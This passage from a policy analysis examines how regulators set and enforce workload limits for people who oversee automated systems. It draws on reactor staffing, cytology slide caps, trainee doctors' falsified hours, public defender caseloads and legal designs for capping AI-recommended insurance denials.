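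Part 108 is not yet law. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the White House had been reviewing the final version since July and had not finished by 3 December 2026, four days before the legal deadline. The final text may treat supervision differently from the proposal. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* describes Part 108 as complementing the existing drone rules, so the limit of one drone per pilot would still apply to ordinary flights.

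### From four operators per reactor to four reactors per operator

Nuclear power has the longest experience of moving from a fixed staffing number to a demonstrated one. In 1983, after the accident at Three Mile Island, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted a table of minimum staffing for each shift. A plant with one running reactor needed two senior operators and two operators. A plant running two reactors from one control room needed two senior operators and three operators. Each fuelled reactor also had to have a licensed person at its controls at all times.

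The table stopped at three reactors. The company NuScale later designed a plant with up to 12 small reactors and a single control room. The existing rule would have required a person at the controls of each reactor. NuScale argued that this was unnecessary because its reactors could shut down and cool themselves without operator action.

The NRC already had a procedure for such requests, published in 2005. An applicant describes how the plant will run, divides the tasks between people and automation, and analyses what each task demands. It then proposes a crew and tests it in realistic conditions, usually in a simulator, with difficult events such as several failures at once. Evaluators check whether the crew completes the necessary actions in time, and measure its workload and situation awareness. The test can make several reactors need attention together, which directly addresses the weakness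 of the fan-out formula.

The NRC's old staffing table required four operators for one reactor. NuScale first proposed six licensed operators for 12 reactors. After more simulator tests with a smaller crew, it asked for three, and the NRC approved its plan in 2021.

Most of that change probably comes from the reactor. If the plant can cool itself, an operator has less to do, and a mistake or delay matters less. The evidence for three operators is limited, because people in a simulator know that evaluators are watching and that something will soon go wrong. On real night shifts, nothing may go wrong for months. No NuScale plant operates commercially yet, so nobody knows how well three people will monitor 12 reactors over several years.

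In 2024 the NRC proposed making this approach standard for advanced reactors. Under its proposed Part 53, each applicant would submit its own staffing plan, supported by evidence from human-factors engineering, instead of starting from the table.

### Who has to produce the evidence

US regulators of drones and nuclear plants both began with a low limit on machines per person, which suited machines that needed constant attention. Companies whose machines were more automated had to apply for an exception. Both regulators later proposed rules that would let companies use a ratio they had shown to be workable, without needing an exception. Airlines make a similar case when they ask to exceed the limits on pilots' duty hours.

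Not every country has followed this path. European countries have mostly gone straight to approving each driverless service, and China has a fixed ratio but no published way to earn a higher one. In the United States, nobody set a ratio for robotaxis, so Waymo could reach about 43 vehicles per agent without having to show a regulator that 43 was safe. Waymo voluntarily commissioned an outside audit of its remote assistance in 2025, which found that the programme followed the industry's own best practice. The company still keeps its request rate confidential.

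A default ratio can therefore be useful even if it is badly wrong. NuScale ran simulator tests with a smaller crew because it could not otherwise operate with one. A default of three vehicles per assistant would have given Waymo a similar reason to show a regulator how often its cars request help and how long they wait for it. The drawback is that a company with a safe system must hire people it doesn't need until the regulator has examined its data. A regulator with few specialists might take years to do that, delaying robotaxis that could be preventing crashes.

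A demonstrated ratio also applies only to the machine and the job that the company tested. NuScale's figure of three operators applies only to its own reactors, and the Sunflower Labs waiver covers only that company's drones. Software for AI agents changes far more often than a reactor does. If an agent works alone for 30 minutes and each check takes 10, the formula gives four agents per supervisor. An update that lets the agent work alone for two hours raises the figure to 13 if checks still take 10 minutes. But if the agent does more in those two hours, each check may take 40 minutes, which brings the figure back to four.

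## Can a regulator check compliance, and how do organisations respond?

A limit on cases or machines protects people only if someone notices when an organisation breaks it. Supporters of numerical limits think the biggest advantage of these limits is that they are easy to check, because an inspector can count a reviewer's decisions but can't see how carefully she made them. Inspections of cytology laboratories partly support this claim.

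### Fifty-two days over the limit

In March 2024 inspectors from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees US laboratories, visited a hospital laboratory in Edinburg, Texas. According to CMS's *Statement of Deficiencies* (2024), the laboratory's own daily workload sheets showed that one screener had exceeded the limit of 100 slides on 52 of 72 days.

The inspectors also re-examined 248 slides that the laboratory had reported as negative. They faulted only one, which had too few cells for a reliable result. At 4.8 minutes per slide, this check would take about 20 hours, and it leaves uncertain whether the workload harmed the quality of the screening. If one in 200 negative slides contained a missed abnormality, a random sample of 248 would include none of them about 29% of the time. The workload sheets were enough to prove a breach without this check.

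However, the inspectors could prove the breach only because the screener had filled in the sheets honestly, and a screener who falsely wrote "100" every day would have passed. The laboratory also had no record of the hours this screener spent on slides, so nobody could check that the work took at least eight hours. It had no daily counts for three contract screeners for some years, and a manager said, "Contractors do not record their workload here." The federal limit covers all of a person's work, so a contractor could exceed it without any single laboratory knowing.

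CMS's *Statement of Deficiencies* (2022) describes similar gaps at a laboratory in Dubuque, Iowa. One screener left the hours blank on all 34 days that inspectors checked, and estimated them later when copying the entries into a computer. When the inspectors asked about the screener's personal limit, the answer was "I'm not sure. I think 60 or 80." The next morning the laboratory director produced a document stating the limit, but it was dated after the inspection had begun. CMS's *Statement of Deficiencies* (2023) and CMS (2025) report missing workload records and poor procedures for personal limits at two more laboratories.

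These reports can't show how common the failures are, because they describe only laboratories where inspectors found problems. Failures could also be more common than the number of reports suggests. The GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, found limited evidence that state inspectors missed some serious deficiencies (GAO 2006).

The Texas sheets also suggest that the limit had become a target, despite the federal ban on using it as one. On the 52 days over the limit, the screener averaged about 105 slides and never exceeded 111, as one would expect from someone aiming for 100 and overshooting slightly. The laboratory's policy set every screener's limit at the legal maximum. Its director had set no personal limits for the two pathologists who also screened slides, "because we don't come close to the federal limit".

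Elsheikh (2012) told a federal advisory committee that many laboratories were attracted to higher productivity once imaging devices had doubled the limit. Some encouraged screeners to meet "productivity expectations", which they said were not quotas. An inspector would struggle to tell the two apart. Likewise, if the law allowed each employee of a benefits agency to decide at most 100 claims, the agency might start to expect 100 from someone who used to decide 80.

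### What an inspector would look at

| Duty | Evidence | What it proves | How to fake it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum cases per day | Decisions per login | How many cases each account closed | Share logins, or leave out contractors |
| Minimum time per case | Times of opening and decision | How long the file was open | Leave it open while doing something else |
| Effective review | Sampled files, written reasons, interviews | Whether reviewers weighed the evidence in those cases | Paste in stock reasons, or have AI write them |
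| Setting one's own limits | Capacity tests, monitoring results, corrective action | Whether the agency measured its reviewers and responded | Plant easy seeded errors, or write the records afterwards |

Counts should be more reliable in AI review than in cytology, because software can record each decision automatically. But the employer controls the software, so an inspector would want to check the log against another record, such as payroll. If a benefits agency decided 420 claims on a day when payroll shows only two reviewers at work, those two averaged 210 claims each, even if more people were logged in.

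Effective review is harder to check from records, but an inspector can pick ten refusals and ask the employee to explain each one with the file open. Employees who relied on stock reasons are unlikely to be able to do this convincingly. But the interviews take time and reveal little about the thousands of claims outside the sample. Laws can shift some of this work to the deployer by requiring the deployer to prove that the review was real, as Colorado does with its list of rebuttal evidence.

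An inspector can probably best check a process-based duty by repeating part of the agency's capacity test. The Iowa laboratory could produce a missing document overnight, but an agency would find it much harder to achieve a good catch rate overnight on errors that someone else had planted.

### Trainee doctors' timesheets

The best evidence on false reporting comes from limits on trainee doctors' hours. In the first year of the 80-hour weekly limit, Harvard researchers found that 43% of interns were working more than 80 hours, while the accrediting body found violations at only 5% of training programmes, according to American Medical News (2006). The difference between counting interns and counting programmes is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

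*Duty Hour Reporting*, by Byrne, Loo and Giang, is the most informative survey because 572 of the 650 residents at their institution responded. Of those who answered the question, 23% admitted to falsifying their hours at least occasionally, though only about 4% did so frequently or always. In *General surgery residents' views on work hours regulations*, 25% of 965 residents under-reported their hours and 16% said somebody had told them to report inaccurately, but the response rate was only 13.1%. Pacific Standard's *When Hospital Regulations Go Too Far* describes a survey in which more than 60% admitted to falsifying hours, although only a fraction of the invited hospitals took part. The true rate probably varies a lot between hospitals and specialties.

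Among residents who had falsified their hours in the survey by Byrne and colleagues, 41% mainly wanted to protect their programme from the accrediting body, 27% mainly feared punishment, and only 7% blamed pressure from a supervisor. A resident suffers too if her programme loses accreditation, so the penalty for breaking the limit gives her a reason to hide the breach. A reviewer might hide her workload for the same reason if her employer could lose its contract over a violation.

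Automatic records reveal more violations than self-reports. In *Pediatric trainees systematically under-report duty hour violations compared to electronic health record*, Dziorny, Orenstein and colleagues (2019) used computer logs to work out when trainees at a children's hospital started and finished work, and compared the results with the trainees' own reports for 603 four-week periods. The logs showed more violations in 36.8% of the periods and fewer in 17.9%. In another 168 periods the trainees had reported no shifts. AHRQ PSNet's *Duty-hours monitoring revisited* (2013) summarises a study in which parking records also revealed more violations than self-reports.

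Some misreporting of hours is unintentional. In *Assessing Physicians’ Recall Bias of Work Hours With a Mobile App*, 18 doctors underestimated their hours by about 12% in interviews, compared with an app that tracked their location. Computer logs also undercount hours, because they miss any work a doctor does before logging in or after logging out.

A limit can still change how long people work. After South Korea passed a law in 2015 limiting residents' hours, interns' average working week fell from 114 hours in 2016 to 88 in 2019, according to *Changes in the working conditions and learning environment of medical residents*. The law allows 80 hours plus eight for training, so the 2019 average was equal to the legal maximum, and many interns probably still exceeded it. In 2019, 23.9% of the trainees surveyed still worked more than 36 hours in a row.

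Queensland's nurse ratios are a better example of a limit that worked as intended, because deaths fell at the hospitals that had to follow them. Nurse ratios may also be easier to enforce because nurses can count their patients and usually want the ratio followed, whereas a resident who reports working too many hours in a week may harm her own career.

### What a review log can show

Software at the benefits agency could record when an employee opened each claim, which documents she viewed and for how long, what she changed, and whether she overrode the recommendation. A regulator could use this log to show that a review was nominal much more easily than to show that it was real. If she never opened the payslips, she almost certainly didn't check the claimant's income. If she did open them, she may have read them carefully or left them on the screen while she answered a phone call. A change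 or an override doesn't prove that she reviewed the claim properly either, since she may only have corrected a spelling or guessed.

A minimum time per claim makes the log even harder to interpret. Suppose 70 of an employee's 100 daily claims need only one minute each, but a law requires at least three. She spends 140 minutes a day waiting for the minimum time to pass and has that much less time for the hard claims, yet the log shows perfect compliance.

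She could avoid the wait by opening several claims at once and letting their timers run together. An inspector could catch this by adding up the logged times. If she decided 420 claims in a 420-minute day, with three minutes logged for each, the total would be 1,260 minutes. A large cluster of decisions just after the three-minute mark would also be suspicious, because genuine review times usually vary.

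In *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, Janssen (2026) argues that a log can support a legal finding about a particular event, such as whether a person was able to intervene, only if it classifies events in the categories the law uses and records the relationship on which the answer depends. Suppose the agency's log shows that a claim reached an employee at 10:14 and that the system stopped the claimant's payments at 10:15. To establish whether she could have prevented this, the log would also have to show whether she had authority to refuse at that moment and how long she had to use it. The agency should probably also record how many other claims were waiting for her, since one minute is of little use to someone with forty claims in her queue.

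The argument is sound, because nobody can recover a fact from a record that doesn't contain it. A court can also hear witnesses, so a gap in the log need not decide the case. Janssen presents the two conditions as necessary but not sufficient, since a log that looks complete may be false. Protecting a log against tampering proves only that nobody altered it later. An agency could therefore satisfy the AI Act's logging rules and still have no evidence that its employees were able to intervene.

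Janssen's test covers yes-or-no facts and leaves out broader judgements. It could help establish that an employee had the power and time to intervene, but it would be less useful for deciding whether her reviews were "effective". Janssen plans to give three groups of experts the same cases with increasingly detailed logs and compare their answers, but has not yet run the experiment.

### Promising to pay for missed errors

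If clients can't see whether a company's human review is real, the company could promise to pay them a penalty whenever an error gets through. Andreas Bauer's *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* models how large a contractual penalty courts would enforce, but does not cover fines from regulators.

The penalty has to be larger than the loss because clients can't prove every error. Suppose a missed error costs a client £10,000 and the client can prove half of such errors. A penalty of £10,000 would cover only half the losses on average, so the client needs £20,000. Promising to pay that much would be expensive for a company whose review is a sham, so the promise is a fairly good sign of real review. But courts often refuse to enforce penalties above the actual loss. English courts can allow them if the penalty protects a "legitimate interest" and isn't out of all proportion to it.

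Bauer's central assumption is that a court will accept human oversight as a legitimate interest only if penalties of the size people expect are large enough to separate real review from sham review. This makes expectations self-fulfilling. In the English example, courts enforce four times the loss when they accept the interest and only the loss itself when they don't. If people expect courts to enforce twice the loss, about 46% of cases qualify, and the average penalty that courts enforce is

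0.46 × 4 + 0.54 × 1 = 2.38 times the loss

Expectations therefore rise until they reach four times the loss. If they start below the tipping point of 1.77, they fall instead. For example, if people expect only 1.5 times the loss, about 1% of cases qualify, the average drops to 1.03, and expectations soon settle at one, where no promise can separate real review from sham review.

A temporary shock could push expectations below the tipping point, because a promise is worth little if the company can't afford to pay. In the model, if insurers withdraw cover and companies can pay only 1.5 times the loss, expectations fall below it within three periods and don't recover when the insurance returns.

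These results follow from the assumptions, and Bauer verified the core logic with the proof-checking software Lean, but the assumptions are much less well supported. Bauer knows of no court that has ruled on whether human oversight is a legitimate interest. A court might recognise it as one solely because the AI Act requires effective oversight, regardless of the penalties people expect, and the tipping point would then disappear. The result also requires courts to enforce the full fourfold penalty even when people expect less. If courts enforced only the expected amount, expectations of two or three times the loss would both fall to one times the loss. Companies could also avoid the problem by writing the penalty as a price reduction, which English courts don't review in the same way. Bauer accepts that the harm can't exceed the cost of redrafting the contract.

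A legislature can set fines directly, so it doesn't face this trap, but the fine it needs still depends on how often the regulator can prove a breach. If an agency saves $100,000 by rushing its reviews and the regulator can prove one breach in ten, the fine must exceed $1 million to make rushing unprofitable. If the regulator can prove nine in ten, a fine of about $111,000 is enough. This is a good argument for numerical limits, provided the number measures something close to what matters.

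### The cost of watching the reviewers

Keeping a detailed log of reviews also means monitoring the employees who do them. The log may be meant to prove that nobody was rushed, but a manager can also use it to find out who is slowest. Stronger proof of attention would require more intrusive methods, such as tracking eye movements or recording screens. The app that corrected doctors' estimates of their hours did so by tracking their location.

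In a 2023 meta-analysis of 94 samples with more than 23,000 workers, Daniel Ravid and colleagues found that electronic monitoring increased stress, and they found no evidence that it improved performance. Workers had better attitudes towards monitoring that was transparent and less invasive. The study covered workers in general, and reviewers may be more willing to accept monitoring that protects them from excessive caseloads. Dziorny and colleagues also point out that automatic records would save trainees from having to fill in timesheets.

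A regulator can check caseload limits by counting only decisions and hours. Proving from a log that review was effective could require recording almost everything an employee does. That loss of privacy is a reason to prefer simple counts, or to test reviewers with deliberately planted errors, which doesn't require recording every click.

### Who pays when an overloaded reviewer misses an error

Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control. In her comparison, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the system, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. Green made a similar criticism of human oversight in government.

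A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 partly fits this description. One of Uber's self-driving test cars hit a pedestrian while its safety driver was distracted by a phone. Investigators also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about automation complacency. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. But she had only one car to watch and could have braked, so she had more control than a benefits employee with a minute for each claim.

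*Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026) presents Marnie Morella Silva Urdaneta's comparison of Spanish and French law. In Silva Urdaneta's view, a signature alone should not make someone liable. A court should ask whether the person had the relevant information, understood the system, could realistically disagree with it and had the power to intervene. An employee with a one-minute limit probably could not realistically disagree, even if she had formal authority to refuse.

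Her employer is not automatically liable. Under Silva Urdaneta's approach, a court must still decide who controlled the conditions that mattered and whether poor oversight caused the harm. The agency controls the caseload, but the system's supplier may be responsible for a screen that hides the payslips. CMS divided responsibility in a similar way in Texas. It held the laboratory director responsible for the excess slides and the contract screeners responsible for not recording their own counts.

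The employee's own liability also depends on the country. In France, employees who stay within their assigned task are generally not personally liable to outsiders. In Spain, an employer who pays compensation can in principle recover the money from the employee.

Causation is hard to prove because even a careful reviewer misses some errors. Courts can sometimes compensate a person for a lost chance instead. Suppose a hurried reviewer misses an error that costs a claimant €10,000. In the benefits agency's illustrative tests, reviewers caught 20% of errors with one minute per claim and 80% with four. If reviewers with four minutes still catch every error they would have caught in one, they would catch 60 of every 80 errors that hurried reviewers miss. The claimant lost a 75% chance of a correct decision, so a court might award €7,500.

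The claimant could make that calculation only because the agency had tested its reviewers. An agency that did no testing would leave claimants with much less evidence, so the risk of being sued may discourage careful testing unless the law makes failure to test a breach in itself.

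## Who should set the number, and how could it be written?

A legislature can make failure to test reviewers a breach, and it can also set a numerical workload limit. The District of Columbia's *Cytology screening* statute requires the mayor to adopt rules that limit each screener to 100 cell slides in 24 hours. US courts once struck down some limits on work, including New York's 60-hour week for bakers, which the Supreme Court overturned in 1905. The Court abandoned that approach in the late 1930s and now requires little more than a rational reason for such limits. A state could therefore probably cap the caseloads of health insurers' reviewers, although federal law would exempt many employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves.

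The harder questions are who should choose the figure, on what evidence, and how anyone can change it later.

### Five possible rule-makers

| Who sets the number | Speed | Expertise | Accountable to | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Slow, except after a scandal | Usually low | Voters | Needs a new law |
| Agency | A few months to several years | High if it employs specialists | Legislature and courts | Needs a new rule |
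| Standards body | Often years | High, with much of it from industry | Mainly its members | Periodic, by committee |
| Professional body | Fairly fast | High | Its members | Easy, but rarely binding |
| Court deciding a dispute | Slow, and after the harm | Depends on the witnesses | Higher courts | Waits for another case |

An agency seems the best choice in theory, but it may not use its power to revise the number. The US health department took more than three years to set the limit of 100 slides and has kept it since 1992. Professional bodies can agree on a new figure but cannot impose it. In 2011, four other organisations unanimously endorsed the American Society of Cytopathology's proposed maximum of 70, yet the federal ceiling stayed at 100 (Gagnon 2012, *Introduction to Semi-Automated Cytology Workload*). Screeners also have an interest in the number, because a lower limit creates more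 jobs for them.

### A blank for the agency to fill

In the *Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988*, the U.S. Congress required a limit on how many slides one person may screen in 24 hours but left the health secretary to set the number in standards. The standards also had to require laboratories to record slides and hours, and had to provide for rechecks and for testing screeners, under normal working conditions where practicable.

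This is a good division of labour. Elected politicians decided whether to limit workloads, and officials with access to specialists chose the figure. The department could not leave the choice to laboratories, and a laboratory that disliked the number could hardly argue that Congress had never authorised one. But Congress did not say what evidence the figure should rest on or when the department should reconsider it, which may help explain why an expert guess has lasted so long.

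A law on AI review could fill both gaps by requiring an insurance department to set the maximum number of AI-recommended denials that one reviewer may decide in a day, publish the tests used to set the limit, and repeat those tests every three years.

It could also specify in advance which changes justify a new figure. Under the New York State Senate's *Clinical laboratories and cytotechnologists examining Pap smears* (2024), the state's health department may raise the slide limit for laboratories that use federally approved technology, but never above the federal maximum. If federal regulators raised their limit, New York's department could raise the state's by regulation, while the D.C. Council would have to amend its statute.

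### The nursing home figures that never took effect

Another federal staffing rule shows what can happen when an agency sets a number without such an instruction. US nursing homes that take part in Medicare or Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes, must provide nursing that is "sufficient to meet the nursing needs" of their residents. They must also use a registered nurse for at least eight consecutive hours a day. In May 2024 CMS, which runs both programmes, added two kinds of number:

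- a registered nurse on site 24 hours a day, seven days a week;
- at least 3.48 hours of nursing per resident per day, including 0.55 from registered nurses and 2.45 from nurse aides.

A home with 100 residents would have needed 348 hours of nursing a day, or 43.5 eight-hour shifts. Registered nurses would have worked at least 55 of those hours and aides at least 245.

The agency had declined to set a ratio in 1974, 1980 and 2016, partly for lack of evidence. Its new study, published in 2023, linked more staff to better care but found no level below which quality collapsed and none above which it stopped improving. The agency therefore had little explanation for choosing 3.48 over 3.2 or 3.8, although a minimum can be rational without such a threshold, as a speed limit can.

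Nursing homes and a group of states sued, and two federal judges struck down both kinds of number in 2025, for partly different reasons. Both agreed that CMS could not replace Congress's eight hours with 24, even though the statute says "at least" eight. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Iowa pointed out in *State of Kansas v. Robert F. Kennedy, Jr* (2025) that a home with a registered nurse for 12 hours a day would obey the statute but break the rule.

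The two courts rejected the hours per resident for different reasons. In *American Health Care Association v. Robert F. Kennedy, Jr* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas held that Congress had told homes to staff according to residents' needs, so CMS could not set a minimum that ignored how sick the residents were. The court thought CMS could probably have issued rules on how a home should analyse those needs. The Iowa judge saw no such conflict, because an agency may "quantify a general statutory directive", but rejected the hours under the major questions doctrine. That doctrine requires clear permission from Congress before a federal agency makes a decision of vast economic and political significance, and the judge found that a general power to make "necessary" health and safety rules was not clear enough. The judge relied on the estimated cost of $43 billion,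 the risk that homes would close, and the existing standards in 38 states.

Congress then barred CMS from enforcing the numbers until 30 September 2034. CMS's *Repeal of Minimum Staffing Standards for Long-Term Care Facilities* (2025) removed them altogether from 2 February 2026, citing staff shortages and the risk of closures, especially in rural and tribal areas. The notice also attributes the Texas ruling to the major questions doctrine, though the judge expressly declined to rule on it.

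Two duties in the 2024 rule survived the repeal, as Manatt's *Trump Administration Repeals Minimum Staffing Standards for Long-Term Care Facilities* confirms. Each home must still assess what resources its residents need, and states will have to report what share of Medicaid payments goes to care and support staff. The plaintiffs had barely argued against either duty, perhaps because both cost far less than extra nurses. So the survival of the assessment, a process duty, is poor evidence that it protects residents. Hospital staffing committees, which have a similar task, had no measurable effect on staffing.

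Suppose an AI law requires "meaningful human review" and lets a federal agency make necessary rules. Under the Iowa judge's reasoning, the agency could define "meaningful" as a limit of 60 cases a day in one industry, but it might need clearer permission to cap every important AI decision in the country. Under the Texas judge's reasoning, the wording of the law matters more. If the law says that review must suit the complexity of the case, a flat limit of 60 would be vulnerable to challenge, while separate limits for simple and complex cases might survive. If the legislature had required at least two minutes per case, the agency could not demand four.

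These are only two trial-court rulings, and state courts apply their own doctrines to state agencies. A legislature can avoid most of the argument with one sentence like the one in the 1988 laboratory statute. The agency would still have to explain its figure, because US courts set aside arbitrary rules. Neither judge decided whether the 3.48 figure was arbitrary.

### Routes to a figure in the EU

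The EU's AI Act contains no similar instruction. The European Commission can amend some parts of the Act by itself, such as the list of high-risk uses, but not the oversight duties, so only less direct routes remain.

A technical standard could include a figure, but providers may choose not to follow standards, and standards under the Act mainly support the duties of providers. A more promising standard would require each provider to test reviewers and state a maximum workload in its instructions, which deployers must follow. If the standards bodies don't deliver a suitable standard, the Commission can write "common specifications" instead. A provider that departs from these must justify that its own solution is at least as good, so a figure in them would have more force than one in a standard. The Commission could also suggest a caseload in guidelines. Regulators would probably take these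 seriously, but they don't bind the courts.

A numerical limit that binds every deployer would need new legislation from the European Parliament and the member states' governments. One country could perhaps act alone to protect its reviewers. The Act allows national laws that are more favourable to workers when employers use AI, and a cap on how many recommendations an employee must check might qualify. A national cap to protect claimants would be harder to defend legally, because the Act is supposed to create one set of rules for the whole market.

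Any binding figure would also have to be proportionate. EU courts ask whether a measure is suitable for its aim, whether something less restrictive would work as well, and whether its burden is excessive. An insurer facing a limit of 60 denials a day would probably argue that compulsory testing protects patients equally well at less cost. The legislature could answer with evidence that reviewers catch fewer errors above 60, or that insurers gamed earlier tests.

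The evidence for a limit need not be conclusive. In 1996 the EU's Court of Justice rejected most of a British challenge to the directive that contains the 48-hour working week, holding that lawmakers need not wait for scientific proof before they act on workers' health. It annulled only a sentence that favoured Sunday as the weekly day of rest, because lawmakers had not explained why Sunday was healthier than any other day. An approximate caseload limit with a reasoned explanation would therefore have a fair chance of surviving a similar challenge. One figure for all high-risk AI would be harder to defend, since under the Act oversight should match the risk and the context.

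### Public defenders' caseloads

US public defenders, who represent people too poor to hire a lawyer, have had recommended caseload limits for half a century, although their work, like reviewing a denial, takes professional judgement. According to ABA Journal's *Assignment load for public defenders needs to decrease, says data-based study*, the best-known limits began as a sketch on a cocktail napkin at a hotel near San Diego in 1972. A national commission adopted them the next year. Under these limits, a lawyer should handle no more than 150 felonies, 400 misdemeanours, 200 juvenile cases or 25 appeals a year.

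According to ABA Journal's *Public Defenders*, the standard implied 13.9 hours per felony and 5.2 per misdemeanour. A full caseload of either type would take about 2,080 hours, or 52 forty-hour weeks with no holidays or training. The standard also counted a burglary and a murder as one felony each.

The *National Public Defense Workload Study* (2023) replaced the single felony figure with hours for each type of case. It drew on 17 earlier workload studies, according to SMU's *Using the National Public Defense Workload Study*. In such studies, a panel of experienced defence lawyers typically estimates how much time competent work requires. The averages include 35 hours for a low-severity felony, 57 for a medium-severity one and 167 for a sex crime. A lawyer could defend 59 people accused of low-severity felonies in 2,080 hours, but only 12 accused of sex crimes.

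These figures are much better than the napkin's, but they are still expert estimates. The experts do this work themselves and may prefer lighter caseloads, and their hours aren't based on a comparison of how defendants fared. A regulator could produce a first figure for AI review the same way, by asking experienced claims doctors how long each type of denial takes to review, and then test whether doctors who take that long catch the errors.

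Washington State's Supreme Court, which makes rules for lawyers as well as deciding cases, turned the study into binding limits. HeraldNet's *Washington's Supreme Court slashes public defender caseload limits* reports that the court asked the state bar for advice in 2023 and that the bar proposed new limits in March 2024. The court adopted them in June 2025. Since January 2026 the annual standard has been 47 felony credits, down from 150 felonies, or 120 misdemeanour credits.

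A credit is one case of average difficulty, and local governments may give harder cases more credits. The Washington Supreme Court's *Adoption of Amendments to the Standards for Indigent Defense* (2025) requires those that do to publish their weights, document the workload behind them and update them periodically. Where a local government has no such system, each case counts as one credit. At 35 hours each, 47 low-severity felonies take 1,645 hours, a reasonable year's casework, but 47 sex-crime cases at 167 hours each would take 7,849 hours, or nearly four years. The case count alone would allow that workload, so the rules' general duty is needed to rule it out. That duty forbids lawyers to accept a workload that interferes with quality representation.

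The court gives local governments up to ten years to comply. They must close at least 10% of the gap each year, so one that started at 150 felonies per lawyer must reach about 140 after a year and 47 within ten years. The bar had wanted compliance within three years. AWC (2025), the association of Washington's cities, complained of confusion over the two timetables, and the court had to clarify its own in an order, *In the Matter of the Standards for Indigent Defense*.

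The bigger problem is funding, because the body that sets a limit may not control hiring. The Washington Supreme Court acknowledges that its rules bind only lawyers and courts, so it can tell a lawyer to refuse the 48th credit but can't make a county hire another lawyer. In *Public Defense Crisis is an Opportunity for Change* (Washington State Bar News, 2026), Robert Boruchowitz calls for major funding and a thorough review of the state's criminal legal system. A medical board that capped its doctors' caseloads would have the same problem, because the insurer decides how many doctors to employ. A limit on AI review should therefore bind the deployer as well as the reviewer.

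Nobody yet knows whether defendants will do better under the new limits. The court has ordered an evaluation after three years, a provision that the laboratory statute lacked.

### One insurer under five laws

Suppose a health insurer employs ten doctors who each decide 120 AI-recommended denials in a seven-hour day, or one every 3.5 minutes. A regulator thinks that 60 a day, or seven minutes each, is about right. Both figures are illustrative. The law could use the 60 in five ways:

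| Legal role of the 60 | Position of the insurer at 120 | Who must prove what |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute ceiling, with a lower limit for each doctor where tests require it | In breach | The regulator proves the count, and good results are no defence. The insurer must show how it set each doctor's own limit. |
| Presumption of inadequate review | In breach unless it rebuts the presumption | The regulator proves the count. The insurer proves that its reviews were adequate. |
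| Safe harbour | Unprotected, but not necessarily in breach | The regulator proves that reviews were inadequate. An insurer that claims protection proves that it stayed within 60 and met any other conditions. |
| Trigger for an audit | Free to continue during the audit | The insurer reports its count. The regulator uses the audit to prove any breach. |
| Benchmark for a figure that the insurer sets and publishes | Lawful if 120 is its published figure and tests support it | The insurer produces the tests and explains why it exceeds 60. The regulator proves that it broke its own limit or ignored bad results. |

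Under the ceiling, the insurer must hire ten more doctors or halve its denials. It might pay more small claims, which would please patients but could raise premiums. Cytology supervisors mostly left individual limits at the legal maximum, so the doctors' individual limits may achieve little unless the law specifies a catch rate at which they must be lowered. The law could also let an insurer use its own data to justify a higher ceiling, as airlines can with pilots' duty hours.

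A presumption lets a fast but careful insurer carry on, as long as the law defines what counts as a successful rebuttal. Suppose the doctors catch 164 of 200 seeded errors, or 82%. Allowing for chance, their true rate is probably between 77% and 87%. That would rebut the presumption if the insurer had to show a rate above 75%, but not if it had to show one above 80%. Without a stated standard, the two sides would argue over what "adequate" means, much as they would under a pure principle. Colorado's presumption serves a different purpose, since it helps decide whether the state's AI law applies at all.

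The safe harbour mainly helps insurers that want certainty. It is also the easiest option to abuse, because a doctor can stay within the limit of 60 and still spend only seconds on each denial. The protection should also depend on other conditions, such as opening the medical record and passing independent tests.

An audit takes relatively little work. Independent doctors spending 20 minutes on each of 400 past denials would need about 133 hours. But patients would bear the errors until the audit ended, so the law should set a deadline and let the regulator order a slower pace in the meantime.

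The duty to publish a figure requires the least from the regulator but depends most on the insurer's honesty. Like other process duties, it has little effect unless the law also sets a minimum catch rate or lets the regulator reject the figure.

All five laws need to define what counts as one denial. Cigna's doctors reportedly signed off on claims in batches of 50. If a batch counted as one decision, a doctor could reject 3,000 claims a day and stay within the limit of 60. Washington's court avoided a similar problem by defining a case as a filing that names a particular person.

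The designs also differ in what happens if 60 is the wrong number. Suppose a doctor can properly review 100 denials a day. The insurer then needs 12 doctors for its 1,200 denials, but the ceiling makes it employ 20. Under the presumption it would instead have to run a set of tests, and under the audit trigger it would have to undergo an audit. Now suppose the right number is 40. A safe harbour would stop the regulator from acting against reviews that are too fast. Under the presumption or the audit trigger, the regulator could still prove that reviews at 60 were inadequate. A regulator that is unsure of its figure therefore risks less by starting with an audit trigger, and the audits would give it the data to correct the figure.
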